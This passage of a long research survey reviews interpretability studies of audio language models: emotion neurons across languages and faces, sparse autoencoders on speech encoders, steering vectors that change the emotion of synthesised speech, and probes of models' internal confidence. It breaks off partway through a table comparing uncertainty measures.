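The sets from different languages overlapped little. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set, was mostly below 0.10. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.10 share 18% of their members. Two random sets would share 0.5%, so the overlap can be well above chance even though most of the selected neurons differ.

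To find neurons that work across languages, the researchers combined each neuron's standardised scores *s* from the eight languages:

combined score = mean of *s* − λ × standard deviation of *s*

A larger λ favours neurons with similar scores in every language. For the four unseen languages, the table shows how much silencing the selected neurons changed recognition of the target emotion, minus the change for the other emotions.

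| Neurons silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | Kimi-Audio | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set from a single language | −5.6 | −15.0 | −9.5 | −6.8 |
| Combined set, λ = 0.3 | −9.9 | −19.3 | −9.5 | −7.9 |

This comparison is demanding because it uses the best of eight single-language sets, chosen after the results were known. Combining languages clearly helped in the first two models and made little difference in MiniCPM-o. Effects weakened sharply when λ rose above about 1, so the benefit seems to come from averaging over varied recordings rather than from requiring consistency. Adding recordings in one language stopped helping after about 50 per emotion.

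The data for each language came from a single corpus, so the experiment can't separate language from recording conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that similarity in neuron activity was associated at least as strongly with whether the speech was acted or natural as with how closely related the languages were. Transfer between English corpora was also uneven in the January study, which suggests that changing the corpus is enough to change which neurons matter.

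### Speech and faces

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used photographs of faces, which contain neither a voice nor words, to test whether models have emotion neurons that serve both hearing and vision. They chose one set of neurons using speech from MSP-Podcast and another using facial images from AffectNet, then silenced each set on both tasks. The table again gives the change on the target emotion, then on the others.

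| Neurons chosen from | Tested on | Gemma-4-12B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Speech | −14.9 / +1.4 | −5.3 / +1.7 | −11.7 / +1.7 |
| Faces | Speech | −8.5 / +0.8 | −4.1 / +0.7 | −7.3 / +1.1 |
| Faces | Faces | −25.8 / +2.5 | −10.3 / +0.8 | −10.4 / +0.3 |
| Speech | Faces | −18.1 / +0.9 | −5.3 / −0.3 | −7.2 / −0.7 |

Silencing the face neurons reduced accuracy on the target emotion in speech, and the drop was 57% to 78% as large as the drop from silencing the speech neurons. Silencing random neurons changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The speech results for MiniCPM-o deserve less weight because its accuracy was 27% before any intervention, and guessing would give 20%.

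Neurons that matter for both tasks can't be specialised detectors of an angry pitch, but they may represent anger as a general category or help the model choose an answer. Zhao and colleagues think it unlikely that the neurons are tied only to the answer word, because the models replied with a letter and the options were in random order. But both tasks listed the same five emotion names as options, so neurons involved in reading those names would also matter for both.

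Text models have emotion representations without any training on voices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the model's activations over stories about each emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its stated preference for that activity, and adding "hostile" lowered it. The researchers stress that this does not imply any felt emotion. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found similar steering effects in nine small text models. Since an audio language model usually starts from a trained text model, some of its emotion neurons may predate its training on sound.

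### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so each property is spread over many numbers and each number takes part in many properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting a hidden state *x* as a longer list *f*, in which only a few entries are active:

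*f* = σ( W_enc *x* + b_enc )

*x̂* = W_dec *f* + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, whose function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero, for example by keeping only the *k* largest. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining entries, called features. Training adjusts both tables of weights to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*.

For example, a hidden state might be (3, 4), and three features might have the directions (1, 0) for laughter, (0, 1) for whispering and (0.6, 0.8) for anger. If the encoder uses the same directions and no constants, it gives the features values of 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, only the largest value, 5 for anger, is kept, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A single feature therefore describes a hidden state in which both numbers were active.

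In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper. The versions they analysed turn each vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Some features matched recognisable sounds, including laughter, sighs and whispering. The best feature for whispering, in HuBERT's layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6, so even a feature with a clear label makes many mistakes.

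If features reflect the speech model rather than luck in training, a second autoencoder with different starting weights should find them again. Aparin and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if a feature in the second autoencoder was active at mostly the same moments. They report that more than half of the features are stable, but this depends on the layer. On read speech, the second autoencoder for HuBERT recovered 7% of the features at layer 1, 29% at layer 4, 48% at layer 7, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. At layer 12, the share fell to 30% on everyday sounds and 37% on music. They don't report this comparison for Whisper. A researcher who finds an "anger feature" in an early layer should therefore check that it reappears in a second autoencoder.

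### Easy to find, hard to erase

To test how concentrated a concept is, Aparin and colleagues removed features in order of how well they distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels. After each removal, they trained a new classifier on the remaining features. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%, before the classifier could hardly recognise "A". Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had removed more than 27%. The paper's claim that erasing a concept takes 19% to 27% of features comes from these two figures, so it rests on one vowel recorded from five speakers. Erasing information about a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features, or a third of the total.

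The classifier strongly affects these numbers. When it was penalised for large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features (3% to 6%) made vowels unrecognisable. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without a penalty because it can use any trace of the vowel that remains. But that version had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable, so neither figure reliably measures how widely the model spreads information about a vowel.

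Recognising a vowel took just one or two features, while erasing it took many more, so the same information exists in many places. If silencing a feature that detects anger well has no effect, the model may still use information about anger from hundreds of other features. Removing all of them risks damaging unrelated abilities, which makes the comparison with other emotions even more important.

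Pushing a model towards an emotion can take far fewer units than erasing the emotion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses six features per emotion, and *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses small sets of neurons. Silencing 0.5% of neurons was enough to change many of the audio language models' answers, but information about the emotion may have remained. A probe trained after the silencing could check this.

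Features found through a probe also need a causal test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe direction that influences a model's behaviour and examines whether the features most closely aligned with it are the ones that carry its effect. Close alignment doesn't guarantee this, so each selected feature needs its own intervention.

### Separating words from tone

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is not trained to keep words and tone in separate features. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one to do so in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoder has 5,120 features, with 256 active at a time. One version reserves 4,096 features for linguistic information and the other 1,024 for paralinguistic information.

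During training, the linguistic features must be usable for recognizing speech sounds, and the paralinguistic features for recognizing speaker, emotion, pitch and loudness. Additional classifiers learn to predict each kind of information from the other group of features, and the autoencoder learns to make them fail. Guta and colleagues then trained new probes to check the result. The table shows the probes' scores on MSP-Podcast when this version of the autoencoder is applied to a speech encoder called SPEAR.

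| What the probe predicts | Linguistic features | Paralinguistic features |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds (error rate, lower is better) | 30.6% | 81.8% |
| Speaker, out of 700 | 20.7% | 76.5% |
| Emotion (balanced accuracy) | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| Pitch (correlation) | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Loudness (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The separation worked much better for speech sounds and pitch than for emotion. Balanced accuracy for emotion was 48% to 60% with the linguistic features and 60% to 68% with the paralinguistic ones, across two encoders and two ways of dividing the features. Some emotion information in the linguistic features may be unavoidable, because the words of a podcast often reveal the speaker's emotion. But these features also retained a lot of information about loudness, so their emotion score doesn't come only from words.

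The separation results from the training and is not evidence of how the encoder organises speech. When Guta and colleagues left out the classifiers that penalise misplaced information, a probe identified the speaker from the linguistic features with 99.8% accuracy on audiobook recordings.

They also combined the linguistic features of one recording with the paralinguistic features of another and rebuilt the hidden states. In 98% of 250 pairs, a probe identified the speaker as the person who supplied the paralinguistic features, while about 99.6% of the speech sounds stayed the same. This test covered speaker identity but not emotion, and it measured the result with probes, so it doesn't show that any model uses the two groups of features differently. A stronger test would pass mixed hidden states to an audio language model built on the same encoder. If the same linguistic features led to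 different answers when combined with calm and with angry paralinguistic features, the model would be using information beyond the words.

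## Changing the emotion of generated speech from inside the model

Silencing neurons can change which emotion an audio language model gives in a written answer, but this doesn't show that a model's hidden states also control how its generated speech sounds. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the words fixed, changing the hidden states while the model generates speech, and measuring or listening to the result.

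### The difference-of-means vector

Most of these experiments use the same kind of steering vector. The researchers run the model on many emotional and neutral recordings, average its hidden states at one layer for each group, and subtract:

v = average of h for the emotion − average of h for neutral speech

While the model generates new speech, they add this vector with a strength α, then usually rescale the result to its original length:

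h′ = h + α v

h″ = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Without rescaling, later layers could receive much longer vectors than they did in training.

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Two neutral recordings give (0, 2) and (2, 2), and two angry ones give (3, 2) and (4, 4). The averages are (1, 2) and (3.5, 3), so v is (2.5, 1). While generating a neutral sentence, the model produces the hidden state (3, 4), which has length 5. With α = 2, the researcher adds (5, 2) and gets (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving it restores the original length and gives (4, 3). A larger α turns the hidden state further towards the direction of v, but never past (4.6, 1.9), which is v scaled to length 5.

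Computing v takes no training, but v contains every average difference between the two groups. If most of the angry recordings came from men and most of the neutral ones from women, adding v would also make the voice sound more male. Researchers therefore prefer recordings in which the same speakers say the same sentences in every emotion.

### Two places to add it

Many text-to-speech systems, including Alibaba's CosyVoice2, work in stages. A language model turns the text into speech tokens, each standing for a short slice of speech. A flow-matching module then starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a spectrogram that fits the tokens, and a third network turns the spectrogram into sound. The system also receives a reference recording of the voice to imitate.

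In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered the flow-matching module of CosyVoice2 and of two systems with no separate language model, F5-TTS and E2-TTS. They computed a separate difference for each position in time and generated speech with each one to test it. The classifier emotion2vec estimated how likely the speech was to express the target emotion. They merged the differences from the 200 best positions into one vector, weighted by those estimates, and added it at every refinement step in every fifth layer (every third in E2-TTS).

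The published code adds the vector only at the positions of the reference recording, so the method seems to work by making a neutral reference look emotional to the model, which then imitates it.

In F5-TTS, similarity to real emotional speech rose from 0.07 to 0.29 as measured by emotion2vec, and from 0.04 to 0.26 as measured by a second model, SenseVoice. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text) rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Listeners also heard series of recordings with increasing α and rated from 1 to 5 how smoothly the emotion grew. The three steered systems scored 4.00, 3.56 and 3.38, against 3.50 for the best competitor. This comparison is loose because Xie and colleagues scored the competitors on demo recordings from the competitors' own developers.

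They also tried to remove an emotion from a voice by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along v:

h′ = h − β ( v · h ) v

where v has length 1. With β = 1, nothing remains along v. They used β = 2.5, which leaves −1.5 times the original amount before rescaling. What they call erasure therefore pushes the voice well past neutral in the opposite direction.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, steered the language model instead. They first tested CosyVoice2 by giving an emotional reference recording to one module and a neutral one to the other. They then compared the pitch and loudness curves of four emotional versions and one neutral version of each sentence, using a correlation that equals 1 when two curves coincide. The average correlations were 0.11 for pitch and 0.31 for loudness when only the language model received the emotional reference, and 0.31 and 0.74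 when only the flow-matching module did. The curves therefore differed more between versions when the language model received the emotional reference. The test didn't cover voice quality, such as breathiness or tension, which the flow-matching module may influence more.

Wang and colleagues chose which layers to steer by training a probe on each one. Emotion was easiest to read from layers 10 to 17 of CosyVoice2's 24-layer language model, and they added the vectors to the attention outputs of layers 14 and 17. Across layers, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with the effect of steering, so it only partly predicted which layers would work well. In a second system, IndexTTS2, emotion was easy to read from shallow layers, but steering most of these layers had only a weak effect. The researchers suggest that the system's built-in emotion setting overrides the added vector there. Even so,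 steering layer 1 along with layers 6 and 8 raised the average probability of the target emotion to 0.48, from 0.25 with layers 6 and 8 alone.

The steering also worked when the text suggested a very different emotion from the target. In these cases, it raised the target emotion's average probability in CosyVoice2 from 0.20 to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for a written instruction.

### Mixing emotions

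If emotions are directions, it should be possible to blend them. Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum,

v_mix = p₁ v₁ + p₂ v₂ + …

with weights taken from disagreements between human raters. If two of three raters called a recording happy and one called it sad, the weights were ⅔ and ⅓. The researchers then checked whether the emotions that gained most in emotion2vec's estimates were the ones with the largest weights.

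*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, 2026) examines why one module of CosyVoice2 might suit blending emotions better than the other. On speakers used in training, probes identified emotion with up to 80% accuracy from the language model and 89% from the flow-matching module. On new speakers, these figures fell to 71% and 62%. The flow-matching module seems to mix emotion with speaker identity, so an emotion vector computed there may also change the voice.

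They also estimated local dimensionality, which describes how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line but quadruples it on a flat surface. In the language model, pooling all the emotions gave a dimensionality 0.84 higher than the average for single emotions, which suggests that each emotion adds directions of its own. In the flow-matching module, pooling lowered it by 1.48. This evidence is indirect because the estimate doesn't show whether the steering vectors use the added directions.

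The table combines steering results from both papers. CREMA-D is a corpus of acted speech. "Order" is the rank correlation between the intended and the measured mix of emotions, and "voice" is similarity to the reference speaker.

| Module steered | α | Order, CREMA-D | Voice, CREMA-D | Order, IEMOCAP | Voice, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.871 | – | 0.888 |
| Flow matching | 1.0 | 0.098 | 0.858 | 0.138 | 0.885 |
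| Flow matching | 1.5 | 0.072 | 0.836 | 0.216 | 0.869 |
| Flow matching | 2.0 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
| Language model | 3.0 | 0.166 | 0.872 | 0.186 | 0.891 |
| Language model | 5.0 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.176 | 0.808 | 0.170 | 0.845 |

Wang, Bailey and Dang conclude that steering the language model consistently gives better control over the mix. But they leave out the results for α = 1.5, where steering the flow-matching module does equally well on IEMOCAP and steering both modules does better. The flow-matching module's scores also rise and fall as α increases, so small differences mean little. Steering the language model has a much clearer advantage in keeping the speaker's voice.

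No method precisely controlled the mix of emotions. With language-model steering at α = 5, the emotion with the largest weight gained the most in 72% of the CREMA-D clips. Weak steering of the flow-matching module reached 66%, even though its rank correlation was about zero.

### When emotions share a direction

Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time, allows a stricter test because its voice and words come from the same hidden states. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) wrote recordings from the Emotional Speech Dataset (ESD) into Moshi's output as if Moshi were speaking them, and computed vectors from the resulting hidden states. Kuli then forced Moshi to say 720 emotionally neutral sentences while adding a vector at layers 0, 8 and 24. The intended words were the same in every condition, so any change in emotion had to come from how Moshi said them.

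| Vector added | Average probability of that emotion | Strongest other emotion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24% |
| Angry | 0.18 | Happy, 0.33 | 32% |
| Happy | 0.48 | Surprise, 0.28 | 62% |
| Sad | 0.65 | Happy, 0.04 | 51% |
| Surprise | 0.14 | Happy, 0.46 | 72% |

Four random vectors of the same size barely changed the emotion scores, so the hidden states influence Moshi's tone. But the vectors for anger and surprise mostly made Moshi sound happy to the classifier. The hidden states contained enough information to tell these emotions apart, since a probe on layer 24 separated angry, happy and surprised speech with 68% accuracy on new speakers, compared with 33% by guessing.

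Much of the failure comes from the vectors. Kuli built each one twice, once from each half of the ten speakers, and compared their directions using cosine similarity. The two anger vectors had a similarity of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. Sadness pointed in a clearly different direction from the other emotions. Averaging evidently captured something that anger, happiness and surprise share, perhaps high vocal energy, whereas a probe can ignore shared features and use the ones that differ.

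Removing half of the shared component raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29 and made anger the strongest emotion. Removing all of it reduced the score to 0.02, so anger depends on the shared component too. Part of the difficulty is Moshi's limited ability to produce angry speech. When Moshi re-rendered real angry recordings, their average anger score fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

Generated sad speech scored 0.65, higher than the 0.45 for real sad speech, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Kuli excluded generated clips with under 1.5 seconds of voiced sound and did not apply this filter to the real ones. In another set of real recordings that passed the filter, sad speech scored 0.72.

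One alternative to averaging is to learn the change. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, added a small trainable layer to an earlier CosyVoice model:

h′ = h + α ε h W

where W is a table of weights trained for one emotion and ε is fixed at 0.001. The accuracy with which emotion2vec recognised the intended emotion rose from 69.7% to 74.3%. Ten listeners raised their ratings of emotional expression from 3.67 to 3.96 out of 5. Tripling α at generation time improved recognition slightly, to 75.9%, but raised the word error rate from 7.9% to 11.6%. As with a powerful probe, training makes the result weaker evidence about the original model.

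### Amplifying neurons in models that speak

*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* applies the method of the emotion-recognition experiments to speech output. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio neutral recordings from ESD and asked them to repeat the sentence in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. Emotion2vec detected the requested emotion in only about 25% of outputs for Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio and 2% for MiniCPM-o.

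The researchers kept only conversions in which the classifier's label matched the requested emotion and the word error rate was at most 0.15, because failed conversions would make the results less clear. They used up to 50 successful conversions per emotion to select the top 0.5% of neurons, with the same four scores as in the recognition studies. The contrastive margin again worked well.

Qwen2.5-Omni's success rate for anger on the test recordings was 0.13%, or about two in 1,500. If the rate was similar on the 1,200 recordings used to find the neurons, the filter would have left only one or two examples for identifying the anger neurons. In the paper's comparison, even ten examples per emotion gave unstable results.

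The researchers changed the selected neurons' gate values in four ways: multiplying them by 1 + α, adding α to them, raising any value below α to α, or setting them to zero. Only multiplication consistently strengthened the requested emotions. Setting the values to zero weakened the emotions, which suggests that the neurons help produce them.

Amplifying the neurons chosen for the requested emotion, with α = 1, raised the share of Qwen2.5-Omni's outputs with that emotion by 4.3 points according to emotion2vec and 3.6 according to a second judge, the audio language model Qwen3-Omni. Amplifying neurons chosen for a different emotion, or random ones, changed the share by about half a point at most. For Kimi-Audio, the two judges gave very different gains, 1.2 and 7.7 points. For MiniCPM-o, the share hardly changed.

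More amplification brought a stronger emotion but changed the words. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| α | Gain in points, emotion2vec | Gain in points, Qwen3-Omni | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 20.7 | 204% |

An error rate above 100% means that the model added many words that were not in the text. Estimated naturalness barely fell, so the speech still sounded fluent even though its words no longer matched the text. Qwen3-Omni may have responded to emotional wording as well as tone, which would help explain why its estimate of the gain at α = 2 is more than twice emotion2vec's.

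Twenty listeners each heard 100 pairs of recordings from Qwen2.5-Omni, one with amplification at α = 1 and one without, and chose the one that better matched the requested emotion. They preferred the amplified version in 62% of pairs and the original in 27%, and were undecided in 11%. The preference was strongest for happiness (69%) and weakest for anger (54%). Listeners comparing two recordings can hear a slight shift in tone that isn't enough to change a classifier's label, which may be why this effect looks larger than a gain of four points. But the test didn't include recordings made by amplifying random neurons, and changes in wording could have affected the listeners' choices.

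### Where the model decides how to sound

The selected neurons lay mostly in the middle and later layers of the language models, concentrated around layers 11 to 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni and around layers 19 to 22 in Kimi-Audio. The researchers did not amplify one layer at a time, so the number of neurons selected in each layer doesn't show which layers had the most effect.

The researchers then repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module. When they amplified neurons chosen there by the contrastive margin, the share of outputs with the requested emotion rose by 0.1 percentage points as measured by emotion2vec and fell by 0.4 as measured by Qwen3-Omni. The word error rate stayed at 19%. They conclude that emotion is easier to control in the language model than in the synthesis layers they tested.

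That conclusion is reasonable for this method, but the synthesis module may still contribute to expression. The method selects neurons by how often they are active, so it could miss emotion expressed through the size of activations or through combinations of many neurons. The test also covered only one model and one strength. Xie and colleagues changed emotion by steering a flow-matching module, which is part of the synthesis stage. *EmoOmni* (2026) reports noticeably different scores for emotional expression when different speech modules received the same text and instructions from the same language model.

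Steering can affect the voice through the text or through the hidden states that the speech module receives directly. Amplifying neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model altered many of the words, and the speech module may read sadder words more sadly. That module also receives the language model's hidden states, and the system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) likewise adds hidden states to the text before producing speech. An experiment that fixed the text and changed only the hidden states would separate the two effects. The effect through hidden states may barely exist in Qwen3-Omni, whose speech module receives the text without the matching hidden states.

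Text-to-speech systems avoid this ambiguity because the user supplies the words. Steering the language model in these systems clearly affects delivery. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) raised the probability of laughter in CosyVoice3 from 0.02 to 0.79 by changing features in its language model, and also controlled its speaking rate. The most likely explanation is that the language model sets much of the timing, pitch and loudness, and the later stages determine how much of this the listener hears.

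### The same classifier as guide and judge

Many of these results depend on the emotion classifier emotion2vec, and some studies use it both to choose what to steer and to score the outcome. If it wrongly labels loud speech as angry, a search guided by it will find units that make speech louder, and the louder speech will then be scored as angry.

| Study | Role of emotion2vec before scoring | Other automatic judge of emotion | What listeners judged |
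|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Filtered the recordings and chose the positions | SenseVoice | Naturalness, smoothness of increase, removal of emotion |
| Wang and colleagues | Helped choose the layers | None | Naturalness only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Picked the best α, using the test sentences | None | Quality and emotional expression |
| *Neuron-Level Emotion Control* | Filtered the successful conversions | Qwen3-Omni | Which of two clips better matched the emotion |
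| Kuli | Not stated | None | No listeners |

Checking the output with a second classifier reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because two classifiers trained on similar speech can make the same mistakes. The neuron study also had people, rather than a classifier, select the successful conversions. The neurons found this way overlapped only partly with the original ones (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.12), but they lay in similar layers and still raised the share of outputs with the requested emotion by about three percentage points. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on the classifier's selection. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) uses the same kind of difference vector to reduce accents without a classifier to guide the steering.

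The classifier's scores also vary with how researchers use it. The neuron study reports that emotion2vec labelled 97.6% of 500 real ESD recordings correctly. In Kuli's test on the same corpus, the figure averaged 64% across the five categories. The neuron study may have restricted the classifier to those five labels, while Kuli's scores left some probability for other labels.

Listeners can notice differences that barely change the automatic similarity score. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, steering IndexTTS2 with six features chosen for anger gave an emotion2vec similarity to real angry speech of 0.912, compared with 0.910 for a difference-of-means vector and 0.892 for six random features. Twenty people rated how well the speech expressed its target emotion from 0 to 5, and the three methods scored 3.22, 3.10 and 1.82 respectively. The similarity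 scores are close together partly because emotion2vec gives high scores to almost any pair of recordings. Kuli measured 0.71 between unrelated ones.

### What acted recordings leave out

Most of the steering data come from corpora of acted speech such as ESD, RAVDESS and CREMA-D. The actors repeat the same sentences in different emotions, so wording doesn't affect the difference vector. But actors tend to express emotions such as anger and surprise strongly. A vector averaged over their recordings may mostly represent vocal energy, which fits the overlap in Moshi, and may represent mild irritation poorly.

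The studies also use few speakers. The English part of ESD has ten, and Zhou and colleagues used all of them for both training and testing. The neuron study held out two speakers. For them, the gain remained strong for anger, fell for sadness and disappeared for happiness. With only two new speakers, these differences could reflect their particular voices as much as the emotions.

None of the three corpora includes hesitancy or doubt as a category, so the vectors computed from them can't show whether a model's hidden states control how certain it sounds. Computing a certainty vector would require matched recordings of people sounding sure and unsure, such as the 600 that Pon-Barry and Shieber collected.

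## Finding a model's confidence in its hidden states

A measure of internal confidence should predict whether a model's answer is correct. But a model can be wrong for several reasons, and a score that detects one kind of error may miss another.

### Three things a model can be unsure about

Suppose a caller plays a station announcement to an assistant and asks which platform the train to Leeds leaves from. If noise makes "nine" sound like "five", the uncertainty is about what was said. If the announcement gives only the departure time, the uncertainty is about what can be concluded from the audio, and the assistant should say that the recording doesn't mention a platform. If the caller then asks which river runs through Leeds, the answer depends on world knowledge, however clear the recording is.

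The test material determines which kind of uncertainty a study measures. Transcription errors mostly test the first kind, questions the recording doesn't answer test the second, and trivia questions test the third.

### Five measures of confidence

| Measure | How to compute it | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Take the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer, or combine the probabilities of all its tokens | None |
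| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure the spread | Often ten more answers |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of "true" | One more short question |
| P(I know) | Estimate from the question alone whether the model can answer it | One prediction before answering |
| Correctness probe | Train a classifier to predict from hidden states whether the answer is right | Almost none, once trained on labelled answers |

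For semantic entropy, a second model usually decides whether two answers each imply the other, and those that do form one group. If p(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(*c*) log p(*c*)

If seven of ten answers mean platform nine and three mean platform five, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean platform nine, it is 0, even if the train leaves from platform two, so semantic entropy can't detect an error the model makes every time.

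A correctness probe can be a linear probe with two classes, right and wrong. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained two such probes on text models, one on the last token of the question and one on the last token of the answer. Each took a learned weighted average of all layers as input. For French questions put to Qwen3 8B, the question probe had an AUROC of 0.73 and the answer probe 0.82. The answer probe has an advantage because its hidden state also contains information about what the model answered.

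### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, with these confidence scores:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has the higher score in 18 of those pairs, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

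Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the model is right. The five highest scores average 0.85, and four of those five answers (80%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The five lowest average 0.60, but two of those five answers (40%) are right, a gap of 0.20. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.125. Studies often use ten groups rather than two.

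A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but raises the calibration error to 0.24. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60 lowers the calibration error to 0 when all ten answers are in one group, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Probes are often much better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.178 on trivia questions, compared with 0.015 for a probe. On a much harder set, where the model was right only 7% of the time, the errors were 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. Part of the probe's advantage comes from training on 10,000 labelled trivia answers, which taught it how often the model tends to be right.

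### What text-model probes have to beat

*No Answer Needed* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) trained linear probes on text models' hidden states, recorded after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. The models came from three families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. A direction learned from trivia questions also predicted which answers would be right on other sets of knowledge questions. It predicted better than the models' stated confidence and methods that use no internal information, but it worked much less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

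Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* and answered "mostly not". They averaged the difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, then used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. They compared this method with two ways of reading the model's output. Lettered scoring shows the model the options and compares the probabilities of their letters (A, B, C and so on). Cloze scoring compares how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question.

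On three knowledge tests with 12 models, the hidden-state direction was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the best lettered output in all 36 comparisons, but more accurate than cloze scoring in 34. Whether hidden states seem to contain more knowledge than the output can therefore depend on how well the researcher reads the output.

The two papers' results are compatible. *No Answer Needed* shows that hidden states predict correctness better than a model's stated confidence does, while Armstrong and colleagues show that they add little to the probabilities the model assigns to its options. *No Answer Needed* also reads the hidden states before any answer exists, whereas Armstrong and colleagues read them with a candidate answer in place.

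The main exception is TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. There, the direction outperformed the output in 11 of 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. However, a direction computed from the answers alone retained 96% of its accuracy, so most of the advantage may come from how true an answer sounds without the question. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) similarly found that probes help most where models are often confidently wrong. Where confident answers were right 74% to 83% of the time, a probe added little.

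It is fairer to ask how much hidden states add to output measures than which of the two performs better. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states raised the AUROC in all four combinations of model and task, but only by 0.002 to 0.060.

Even a probe that predicts errors better than the model's output may be detecting which questions are hard for any model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted a model's errors from how often five other models failed on the same question, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that on standard tests, a probe on a model's own hidden states did no better than a probe on another model's hidden states. When a model writes its own answer, the wording also gives clues to whether it is correct.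 In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. A probe can still be a useful error detector that takes little compute, without being evidence of self-knowledge.

The difficulty with mathematics fits other findings. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) could read truthfulness from the tokens that contained the exact answer, but their probes carried over only between tasks that needed similar skills. A correctness probe trained on written trivia therefore may not work on questions about a recording.

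### Which output measures work for audio

Two comparisons from 2026 tested measures of uncertainty on audio language models without probing hidden states. They show what a probe has to beat.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on speech, music and environmental sounds. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated predictive entropy, the average of −log p for a whole answer, and a version divided by answer length. They also calculated semantic entropy, a version of it that counts which option each sample chose, and P(True). The table shows the average AUROC across models and tests.

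| Measure | Four tests of understanding and reasoning | Two tests of hallucination and unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
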